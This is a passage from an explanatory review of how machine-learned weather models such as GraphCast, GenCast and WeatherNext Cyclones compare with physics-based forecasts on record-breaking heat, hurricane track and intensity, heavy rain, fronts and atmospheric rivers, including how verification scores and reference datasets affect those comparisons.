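The dilemma can also produce the apparent ceiling. Suppose the temperature follows a bell curve around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the forecast is always 38 °C, the correct average. The forecast is then too low by an average of 1.5 °C on days above 39 °C, 2.4 °C on days above 40 °C, and 3.3 °C on days above 41 °C. The shortfall grows almost in a straight line, although this forecaster has no difficulty with extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that growing errors at larger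 margins are not enough to show a structural limit.

Wessel and colleagues add that GraphCast's forecast is close to the conditional mean, which rarely reaches a record, while HRES simulates one possible outcome and can reach records about as often as the real weather does. Learned models trained on squared error should therefore predict too few records, even if they can extrapolate.

This argument doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. In the table, a random draw from the possible outcomes does slightly worse on the record day than their average, because the draw is no better at predicting which day will be hot. If HRES were just such a draw, it should have had larger errors than a good conditional mean even on the records. Its errors might have been smaller because it tends to forecast higher temperatures, because it shares errors with the analysis used to score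 it, or because the learned models are weaker at the extremes. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the ENS average on more than 80% of the heat records of 2022, whereas a typical ensemble member should be above it about half the time. HRES had a finer grid than ENS in 2022, which may partly explain this.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated the dilemma. They repeated the comparison on cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. They also measured each model's precision (the share of its forecast records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records it forecast), shifting all its forecasts up or down by varying amounts to trace the trade-off between the two. These shifts partly compensate for a model whose only fault is that its forecasts are too mild, but HRES still did better than GraphCast at every lead time. The dilemma therefore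 weakens their case but doesn't refute it.

### Scores that count false alarms

A fairer score covers every day but considers only the part of the forecast above a threshold chosen in advance. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by starting the integral in the CRPS at the threshold t:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here are the scores for the ten days in the example, with the old record of 38 °C as the threshold. Lower is better.

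| Forecast for each day | Score on the record day | Score on each other day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 40 °C, 90% chance of 36 °C | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 36.4 °C, the conditional mean | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 40 °C every time | 0 | 2 | 1.80 |

The true probabilities now score best, and always predicting 40 °C scores worst because of its nine false alarms. The conditional mean scores almost as well as the true probabilities but gives no warning.

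This score requires probabilities, which GraphCast and HRES don't provide. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, derived them by comparing each model's forecasts with the outcomes. If days with a forecast of 35 °C often reach 39 °C, a forecast of 35 °C becomes a distribution that gives 39 °C a substantial chance. The method requires only that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. It corrects forecasts that are consistently too mild and tests how much information a forecast contains about extremes.

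GraphCast beat HRES on the monthly records of 2020 for pressure, temperature, wind and rain at every lead time tested. Biegert and colleagues scored every model against ERA5, while Zhang and colleagues, in their main comparison, scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis.

The result concerns potential skill, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same year they scored. The method gives no probability to values beyond those in its fitting data, so a forecaster who fitted the distributions to past years would rule out every new record and couldn't get the same benefit.

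Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel test on record-breaking events from 2022, in which HRES and three learned models started from the same data and were judged against the same reference. By this measure of potential skill, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently best at longer ones. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

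### Learned ensembles and the heat of 2022

Learned ensembles produce probabilities themselves, so they allow a more direct test. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and ENS, up to five days ahead. All started from ECMWF's operational analyses. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 otherwise.

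| Measure | ENS | ENS after statistical correction | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement over ENS in the Brier score for records, three days ahead | n/a | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

ENS missed many records completely. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than all 50 members had predicted, even 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles gave realistic chances of a record, and nearly as many records occurred as they forecast. The statistical correction reduced ENS's misses to about the learned models' level but made it predict records too often.

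The learned ensembles had slightly more members than ENS, 56 and 64 against 50, which gave them more chances to include the outcome. A much larger ensemble makes a much bigger difference. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) used a relative of FourCastNet to produce 7,424 forecasts for each starting day. This ensemble missed 0.6% of the observed heat extremes, while the 50-member ENS missed 5.8%. The comparison mostly shows the benefit of forecasts that take little computing power, since no weather service has enough to run thousands of physics-based ones.

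Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at how far learned ensembles can go beyond a record. They measured the depth of a record as

d = (x − r) / s

where x is the new value, r is the old record and s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values from year to year. If the record for June is 38 °C and s is 1.5 °C, a temperature of 41 °C has a depth of 2. They compared ENS with four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, using records from 1979 to 2021 and forecasts for 2022.

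For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than ENS's at the old record, and 55–62% better at a depth of 2. Their advantage shrank at longer lead times, but ten days ahead it was still 26–46% at a depth of 2. They also did better on cold records in nearly every comparison.

This doesn't mean that learned models forecast heat better the more extreme it gets. Heat reached a depth of 2 in only 28 cases in 2022, counting each grid cell and time separately. ENS predicted such temperatures about eight times as often as they occurred, so much of the learned models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over ENS came from occasions when no record fell. When heat records did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of ENS. But when cold records fell, its average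 threshold-weighted error at a depth of 2 and two days ahead was about half that of ENS.

The false alarms may not contradict Wessel and colleagues' finding that ENS predicted too few heat records, because the two teams counted different events. Wessel and colleagues counted a record when ECMWF's operational analysis exceeded the old ERA5 maximum, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5 for both the new temperature and the old maximum. The false alarms are also for temperatures far beyond the old record.

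The choice of reference dataset matters more for records than for ordinary weather. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched the reference to the operational analysis, the three models trained on ERA5 mostly did worse than ENS at the level of the old record, though they usually did better far beyond it. WeatherNext 2, whose training included the operational analysis, did much better than the others on overall temperature scores.

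They also repeated the 2020 comparison between HRES and the learned single forecasts. On the same heat and cold records, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. The earlier ranking for temperature therefore depends on the reference. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with every combination of references.

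At 5,778 weather stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, compared with the physics-based ENS. The learned ensembles completely missed 50–52% of the station records, while ENS missed 62–63%. The learned models' advantage was smaller at stations than when forecasts were checked against the operational analysis.

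### New to Dubai, familiar elsewhere

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a global model could predict record-breaking weather in a region. It could extrapolate from weaker events in the same region, or it could draw on similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong, which the paper calls translocation.

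One test case is the rain in the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024. Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, and one station recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rain averaged over a square of about 100 km around Dubai peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm from 1979 to 2021. GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing and location, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly well.

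The combination of southerly wind and humidity that carried moisture north over Dubai was unprecedented for the region, though neither was unprecedented on its own and the pressure pattern was not unusual. But the archive contains many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north with as much moisture transport and rain, so GraphCast had plenty of examples from other places.

Sun and colleagues also traced which parts of the input map affected GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai. Nearby weather mattered most, but places from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some influence within a single six-hour step. They take this as support for translocation, but it is indirect at best, because it shows where the model gets information for one forecast, not where it learned its rules. Since its parameters are the same everywhere, GraphCast could learn from a storm over China and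 apply what it learned to Dubai even if it only used nearby inputs.

The FourCastNet experiment is more direct evidence for translocation. Versions trained without strong Atlantic cyclones could still predict some of them after learning from the Pacific, and vice versa. A similar test for Dubai would mean retraining GraphCast without the comparable storms, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive. They found no evidence of extrapolation. GraphCast also did poorly on the most extreme rain (more than 90 mm in 12 hours) from similar storms in the northern hemisphere, although the archive contains events of that strength.

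The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave was a harder case for temperature. It broke national records by several degrees, with temperatures up to 25 °C above normal. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES for this event. According to the review by Messori and colleagues, the learned models were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but worse over the whole region and period. HRES also had smaller errors at short lead times, though not in ordinary summers. This suggests that the learned models struggled to extrapolate. However, HRES was worse at predicting the sharp cooling that followed. One heatwave isn't enough to show whether learned models can extrapolate, and choosing it because it was extreme raises the forecaster's dilemma again.

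### Wind, rain and a warmer climate

Messori and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 review that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than learned models do. Only a handful of the 73 peer-reviewed papers they included dealt explicitly with records. Their conclusion rests mainly on Zhang and colleagues and on case studies, and almost all of that evidence comes from learned models that produce single forecasts. The review excluded preprints, so it left out the October 2026 results for learned ensembles. They mention contrasting results in unpublished work and say they wouldn't be surprised if learned models improved further.

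The newer evidence is strong enough to conclude that some learned models can forecast temperatures beyond local records. Both systematic tests of learned ensembles found that they gave better probabilities than ENS, and station data support this finding. But both tests cover 2022, when ENS had a coarser grid than it does now. The records were also local, so a model may have seen equally extreme temperatures elsewhere in its training data.

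The evidence for wind is weaker. Two days ahead, three of the four learned ensembles tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues beat ENS on wind records by 16–19%, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, only one of the four still beat ENS, while WeatherNext 2 and one other model were about 5% worse.

For rain, the systematic evidence consists mostly of Biegert and colleagues' measure of potential skill, scored against ERA5's imperfect rainfall. Another encouraging result comes from StormGen, a model that generates storms instead of forecasting them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that StormGen, trained without its 96 most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey, still produced storms longer and more intense than any in its training data. But the researchers gave it the first part of each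 storm's rainfall and set it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecast model has to predict from the weather alone that such a storm is coming.

Climate change poses a different problem from local records because it can shift temperature and moisture everywhere at once, leaving fewer comparable examples in other regions. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested this with the stream of moist air that brought extreme rain to California's Oroville Dam in 2017, placing it in a simulated warmer climate and using a physics-based model as the reference. Two learned models from the FourCastNet family lost almost all of the added warming within 24 hours, as their forecasts drifted back towards the climate they had trained on.

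Those are older models, and the evidence isn't all negative. Sun and colleagues' cyclone paper cites work by Rackow and colleagues that found fairly robust short-range skill under climate change. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulations of other climates and of record-breaking events to the training data, so that fewer events are new to the model. Messori and colleagues report that this is largely untested for weather forecasts.

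## How well do learned models forecast hurricanes?

Learned models now predict the paths of hurricanes better than physics-based models do, but most of them greatly underestimate the storms' strength. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones largely avoids this problem because Google trained it on historical storm records as well as on weather maps. In the Atlantic in 2025, it predicted storm position more accurately than the official US forecasts up to three days ahead, and it predicted strength about as well as they did. No model or forecaster yet predicts sudden strengthening reliably.

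### Why the path is easier to predict than the strength

Hurricanes and typhoons are regional names for strong tropical cyclones. A cyclone's path, or track, depends mainly on the winds that carry it along, across hundreds of kilometres around the storm. A 28 km grid represents those winds well. If a model gets their average speed wrong by 1 m/s, the forecast storm is 86 km out of place after a day. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official US forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the NHC's average one-day track error in the Atlantic in 2025 as about 60 km, equivalent to misjudging the storm's motion by 0.7 m/s.

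Forecasters measure a cyclone's intensity by its strongest sustained wind near the surface, which blows in a ring around the eye, often only a few tens of kilometres from the centre. If the wind rises steadily from zero at the centre to 60 m/s at 20 km, then weakens with the inverse square root of distance, its average over a 28 km stretch centred on the peak is about 46 m/s. That average would make a Category 4 hurricane look like a Category 2. ERA5 has a 31 km grid, so even a network that reproduced it perfectly would forecast storms that are too weak. Training on squared error blurs them further.

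Changes in strength also depend on what happens inside that ring, where thunderstorms turn moisture from the sea into heat. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that forecasters have therefore relied on coarse global physics-based models to predict a hurricane's track and much finer regional ones to predict its strength.

A strong cyclone extends higher than a weak one, so winds at greater heights help to steer it. A model that gets a storm's strength wrong can therefore also forecast the wrong track.

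### Good tracks, weak storms

In the studies that Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast, GenCast, FuXi and Aurora generally predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts or the official ones. But FuXi and FuXi-Extreme, a version that adds fine detail, predicted intensity less accurately than ECMWF's HRES. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models predicted the track as well as the American global model but, unlike it, underestimated the low-level winds. A learned model also predicted the track of Typhoon Bebinca better than a regional physics-based model, but its intensity forecasts were worse.

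Hurricane forecast scores depend heavily on the reference data. Researchers usually score cyclone forecasts against the best track, a record of each storm's position and strength that specialists compile after it has ended. Messori and colleagues note that conclusions about intensity can reverse when ERA5 replaces the best track. Cyclones in ERA5 are too weak, so scoring against it favors forecasts that are also too weak.

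AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, underestimated the maximum winds of tropical cyclones worldwide by an average of almost 29 knots (54 km/h) in 2025, according to Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

Part of the intensity error comes from the training schedule. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* describes a model fine-tuned on rollouts of several steps, as the operational AIFS was. Its tracks improved substantially, but its storms were far too weak. A version fine-tuned without rollouts kept most of the track improvement and had a much smaller intensity bias. Beyond 36 hours, it predicted intensity better than the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system, though the IFS is itself poor at predicting hurricane intensity.

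### Training on storm records

WeatherNext Cyclones was trained jointly on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather maps and on IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks for nearly 5,000 storms. The archive gives each storm's position, its maximum wind, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend from the centre (64 knots, or 119 km/h, is hurricane strength). Rasp and colleagues, who use almost the same method in WeatherNext 3, convert these records into targets on the model's grid, and the network learns to predict whether a cyclone is present, where its centre is, and how strong and large it is.

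The model therefore outputs the maximum wind separately, so it can forecast 120 knots even if no point on its wind map comes close to that speed.

Google DeepMind's model estimates a storm's strength from maps with a 28 km grid, whose cells cover roughly 100 times the area of those in the regional models. A smaller version with a 111 km grid also performs well. Google DeepMind says this surprised scientists and that the reason remains an open question. One plausible explanation is that coarse maps contain most of the conditions that control a storm's strength, such as the humidity of the surrounding air and how much the wind changes with height. The National Hurricane Center already uses statistical models that estimate intensity from a physics-based model's forecast of such conditions, and a neural network could learn far more complicated relationships between these conditions and intensity.

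ECMWF's experiment with AIFS supports this explanation. Maier-Gerber and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small correction on top of it, using decision trees and an image-recognition network. The inputs were the predicted track and intensity and the coarse maps of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity around the storm. They trained the correction on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025. The intensity bias shrank from almost −29 knots to about −2, and the average error fell by roughly a factor of three, to around 11 knots, which was statistically indistinguishable from the error of Google's model. The AIFS forecast evidently already contained much of the information needed to correct its intensity predictions.

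Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This held for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. The team says a gain this large would take about a decade at the pace of the past 20 years. At three days, the model's average errors were around 100 km in position and 11 knots in maximum wind.

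### The 2025 season

Those tests used past storms, but the 2025 season provided a real-time test. Every six hours, NHC forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind for up to five days ahead, and after the season it scores these forecasts against the best track.

To compare models fairly, NHC has to account for when each model's run becomes available. It issues its noon UTC forecast at 3 p.m., but the noon run of the American global model isn't ready until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore take the 6 a.m. run and shift it to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon. NHC scores these shifted versions and compares models on the same set of forecasts. For Google's model, it scores the ensemble average.

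The table gives average track errors in the Atlantic in 2025, in kilometres.

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 58 | 97 | 162 | 219 | 301 |
| ECMWF physics-based | 70 | 121 | 190 | 234 | 323 |
| HAFS-A, a US regional hurricane model | 84 | 133 | 198 | 269 | 334 |
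| GFS, the US global model | 85 | 146 | 238 | 410 | 671 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

Three days ahead, Google's error was 18% lower than NHC's and 35% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based model. Five days ahead, the errors of the first four forecasts in the table were within about 20 km of one another.

The intensity errors, in knots, were much closer between Google and NHC.

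| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| NHC official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| HCCA | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| ECMWF physics-based | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Simple statistical baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

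The baseline in the last row uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms developed. For the first two days it beat ECMWF's physics-based model, even though NHC had shifted that model's starting intensity to the observed value. A learned model with a 28 km grid did about as well as NHC's forecasters, and better than HAFS-A up to four days ahead.

The errors were large partly because 2025 was a hard year. Three of the five hurricanes reached Category 5. NHC judges difficulty by the error of the baseline:

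skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Over the whole season, NHC's three-day intensity error was 15.8 knots, compared with 31.6 knots for the baseline, a skill of 50%. From 2020 to 2024, the errors were 10.9 and 19.2 knots, a skill of 43%. NHC's error was 45% higher than in the earlier period, but its forecasters did better relative to how hard the storms were to forecast.

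In the eastern Pacific, Google's model forecast tracks most accurately from two to five days ahead. Its five-day track error was 162 km, compared with 207 km for NHC and 252 km for ECMWF's physics-based model. Its intensity forecasts were less accurate than NHC's at every lead time, and from two and a half days onwards at least one of the HAFS regional models also beat it. At five days, HAFS-A's intensity error was 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 knots for Google's model. Fine-scale physics may therefore still have an advantage at longer lead times, although the five-day comparison covers only 49 forecasts.

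### The 2026 season

Full-season error figures for 2026 are not available yet, because NHC normally publishes its verification in the spring. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary figures through 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model. At five days, its errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of NHC's official forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2025, its advantage had disappeared at that range.

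On intensity, Google's model only kept pace with NHC, and HCCA did best. HCCA combines several models and corrects their recent biases.

Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, Isaias, which formed a month after Franklin's cut-off (NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, eight of them Category 3 or stronger (WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026).

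Google's model had much smaller track errors than any competitor for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September, but its early forecasts changed far more from one run to the next than NHC's did. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts, because officials who order evacuations can't reverse the decision every six hours.

### Hurricane Isaias

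Isaias became a hurricane in the Gulf on 7 October 2026. Its winds peaked at 193 km/h before it made landfall on 9 October as a Category 2 storm near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle.

Conventional models first forecast that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). The learned models forecast a stronger and faster storm, farther east, than the physics-based models did. On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, though it still lay west of Google's (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026).

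Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes a comparison by the company HurriLab. It used the fair energy score, which extends the fair CRPS to positions on a map. The ensembles fell into three groups:

- Google's models did best, with very little difference between versions. More than three days ahead, they predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and they came closest to the right place.
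- The learned ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service came next, well ahead of the physics-based ensembles from the same two centres.
- The physics-based ensembles came last. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average, and they put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

The other learned models forecast hurricane tracks less accurately than Google's but more accurately than the physics-based models. This ranking doesn't hold for intensity. Lowry warned in September that ECMWF's learned ensemble would still underestimate hurricane intensity this season, because the new correction works only with the single AIFS forecast and was not yet in regular use.

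### How much a few storms can show

NHC's tables contain less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 come from about a dozen storms at most, since Google's model wasn't available for the first two. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm also cover mostly the same weather and tend to be wrong together, so one or two badly forecast storms can dominate an average. The GFS had a five-day error of 671 km in the Atlantic in 2025 but only 295 km in the eastern Pacific. The 9 km difference between Google and NHC at five days is too small to show which forecasts better.

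Google's lead over physics-based models in forecasting tracks is much better supported. It appears in the tests on 2023 and 2024, in both ocean basins in 2025, and in the partial figures for 2026. Isaias is a vivid example but adds little statistical evidence.

The comparison with human forecasters is harder to interpret because NHC used Google's model in making its own 2025 forecasts, which probably reduced the official errors. The people scoring the model also aren't entirely independent of it. Franklin, HurriLab founder Wallace Hogsett, and Cangialosi and Martinez of the verification report all co-authored the *Nature* paper. NHC applies the same scoring rules to every model, so this overlap is unlikely to explain differences as large as those for tracks.

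### Rapid intensification

A storm intensifies rapidly when its maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. Rapid intensification is especially dangerous near a coast, where it leaves people little time to prepare.

NHC scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. If forecasters had caught 10 of the 23 episodes and raised 7 false alarms, the index would be 10/30, or 0.33. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) report that NHC's forecasters scored higher than every model available in real time. Google's model had much smaller average intensity errors than HWRF, an older regional physics-based model, but did only about as well on these forecasts,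 so average errors are a poor guide to how well a model handles these cases.

NHC's biggest forecasting success of the season was Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025. NHC gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would strike as a Category 5, the first time it had forecast that strength for a storm that was still Category 1. Its forecasts of Melissa's intensity beat every model's at nearly every lead time. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping, while NHC says that both better regional models and the new learned ensembles made its forecasters more confident. It isn't possible to tell from the forecast record how much each contributed. NHC did less well on other storms, making large errors when Humberto intensified and underestimating how quickly Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

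ECMWF's correction reduced the AIFS error in rapid intensification cases from around 70 knots to 23, close to the errors of the leading learned models. But Maier-Gerber and colleagues found that every system they tested still underestimated the peak of some of these storms. They suggest adding satellite images and measurements of ocean heat, which the correction doesn't yet use directly.

Google has taken another approach and increased its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 for 2026. If a storm has a 2% chance of strengthening rapidly, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 members will show it, while about 20 of 1,000 should. The larger ensemble helps only if the model gives rapid strengthening a realistic chance. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3's average intensity forecasts are slightly better than its predecessor's, but its ensemble members still differ too little in storm strength,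 and running more of them would not correct that.

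## Why are heavy rain and other small-scale weather still hard?

Thunderstorms, squall lines and sharp fronts, like hurricane winds, are hard to forecast because they are smaller than the grid cells of most global models, often last only a few hours, and are poorly represented in the training data. Learned models often predict where and when such weather will occur better than global physics-based models do, but they tend to underestimate its peaks. Finer grids and better rainfall data have begun to help, though the best-documented gains are for ordinary rain.

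### Smaller than a grid cell

Suppose a thunderstorm drops 50 mm of rain in an hour on a circle 10 km across. The circle covers a tenth of a 28 km grid cell, so the cell's average is 5 mm. If the next five hours are dry, the six-hour total is still 5 mm, which looks like light rain. A squall line is a row of thunderstorms that may be hundreds of kilometres long but only 20 or 30 km deep. At 15 m/s, it moves about 320 km in six hours, and it can form and disappear between two of a model's maps.

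Learned models do better on the conditions in which thunderstorms form, because these extend over much larger areas. In one study that Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather matched or beat HRES on RMSE for air instability and the change of wind with height. They didn't consistently beat it on a score that compares patterns over small areas.

ERA5's rainfall is a further problem because it is mostly the output of the 2016 version of the IFS, including its thunderstorm scheme. Data assimilation corrects ERA5's temperature, humidity and wind with observations, but the rainfall comes from short forecasts that start from the corrected states. Until 2026 the IFS tended to drop sea showers near the coast instead of letting them drift inland, so ERA5 probably has the same fault. A network trained on ERA5 learns such errors as if they were weather, and a test against ERA5 won't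 reveal them. Training on squared error then blurs the rain further, because nobody can predict the exact position of a shower days ahead.

*MAUSAM* (2025) reports that, for the South Asian monsoon, all the learned models it covers forecast too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too much light to moderate rain. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) compares GraphCast with IMERG, NASA's rainfall estimate from many satellites. Days with close to 100 mm supply a noticeable part of the season's rain in every region in IMERG, but almost none in GraphCast's forecasts, even one day ahead.

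Such models can still have good average scores. According to the review by Messori and colleagues, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for rain over Bangladesh one to three days ahead. But for extreme rain, it had more false alarms and a lower critical success index than the ECMWF and US physics-based models.

### The Henan rain of July 2021

In July 2021 a weather station in Zhengzhou, in China's Henan province, measured 624 mm of rain in 24 hours and 201.9 mm in a single hour. *A Review of Research on the Record-Breaking Precipitation Event in Henan Province* (2023) reports that 398 people died and that every global operational model missed both the intensity and the location of the heaviest rain.

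Messori and colleagues describe a later comparison of GraphCast, FuXi and HRES on this event. Both learned models captured the large-scale causes: a strong high over the western North Pacific, Typhoon In-Fa, and moist air converging on the region. GraphCast did better than FuXi. In forecasts that started a few days before the event, it predicted the rain's location and development over time better than HRES did. But it predicted too little total rain, even when the forecast started as the event began, and HRES came closer to the observed amount.

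The split is consistent with the difference in scale. The high and the typhoon were large enough for a 28 km grid to represent, and together they largely determined which region would get the rain. The amount depended on thunderstorms, which are too small for such a grid. GraphCast also predicts only six-hour totals, so it can't show that nearly a third of Zhengzhou's 24-hour total fell in one hour.

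### The High Plains front of December 2022

On 21 December 2022 an Arctic cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States. The National Weather Service (2022) reported that temperatures in southeast Wyoming and western Nebraska fell by more than 40 °F (22 °C) in under an hour. Messori and colleagues cite a fall of 13.8 °C in ten seconds. If the front was moving at 20 m/s, the ten-second fall occurred within 200 metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a 28 km grid cell.

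Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. The learned models did not reproduce its extreme sharpness. High-resolution physics-based models produced a sharp front, though weaker than the real one. A simulation on a 600-metre grid improved the structure further but still moved the front too slowly. *Supporting data for: A big chill*, the archive page for the study of this front, describes the simulated structure as similar to a density current, in which heavy cold air pushes under warmer air.

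The study of the front suggests that learned models got the timing right because they had learned how fast fronts usually move. If so, they did well by predicting a typical front, and the same tendency would keep them from predicting what made this one exceptional. This explanation is speculation about a single event, and nobody has shown that learned models are generally better at timing unusual fronts.

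Physics-based forecasts don't always move such fronts too slowly. *WIND-Bench* (2026) examines the same outbreak in HRRR, a US physics-based model with a 3 km grid. At one of the times it covers, HRRR underestimated temperatures most along the front's leading edge, as it would if it had put the cold air slightly too far ahead.

### Why scores disagree about atmospheric rivers

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of air that carries large amounts of water vapour, often from the subtropics towards the middle latitudes. When one hits a mountain range, the air rises and can release days of heavy rain or snow. Forecasters measure its strength by integrated vapour transport (IVT), which combines humidity q with the eastward and northward winds u and v over the depth of the atmosphere:

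IVT = (1/g) √[(∫ q u dp)² + (∫ q v dp)²]

Here p is pressure and g is the strength of gravity. IVT is the mass of water vapour that crosses each metre of the river's width per second. An atmospheric river 500 km wide with an average IVT of 500 kg per metre per second carries 250,000 tonnes of water a second, more than the Amazon.

There are two common ways to score a forecast of such a river. One calculates the error in IVT at every grid point. The other uses a program to detect rivers, typically as long, narrow areas where IVT exceeds a threshold such as 250, and checks whether the forecast has a river where the real one was. The two methods can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. The table shows IVT at five points on a line across a river.

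| | IVT at the five points | RMSE | Does any point exceed 250? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real river | 150, 200, 300, 200, 150 | n/a | Yes |
| Smooth forecast | 160, 210, 240, 210, 160 | 28 | No |
| Sharp forecast, one point out of place | 150, 150, 200, 300, 200 | 71 | Yes |

The smooth forecast has less than half the error of the sharp one, yet the detection program finds no river in it.

Real forecasts show the same conflict. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's RMSE for IVT was 25% lower than HRES's at short lead times and 10% lower at long ones, over the eastern Pacific and coastal North America in the cold season. But in studies that Messori and colleagues review, learned models produced atmospheric rivers that were too small, too weak and too smooth. Along the US West Coast, HRES detected rivers better than five learned models for the first four days. Aurora had some of the strongest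 scores for individual variables but was the worst at detecting rivers.

Tests that rely on detecting atmospheric rivers aren't neutral, because developers designed many of the detection programs for physics-based models and reanalyses. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), which measures how much the forecast and actual river areas overlap, reports that learned models beat HRES in almost all cases. It checks forecasts against ERA5, which may favour the learned models. The learned models predicted the position of landfall better than HRES in North America but worse in Europe and Australia. In one case, AIFS gave the best overall forecast among the learned models but missed an area of intense moisture transport over British Columbia that HRES predicted.

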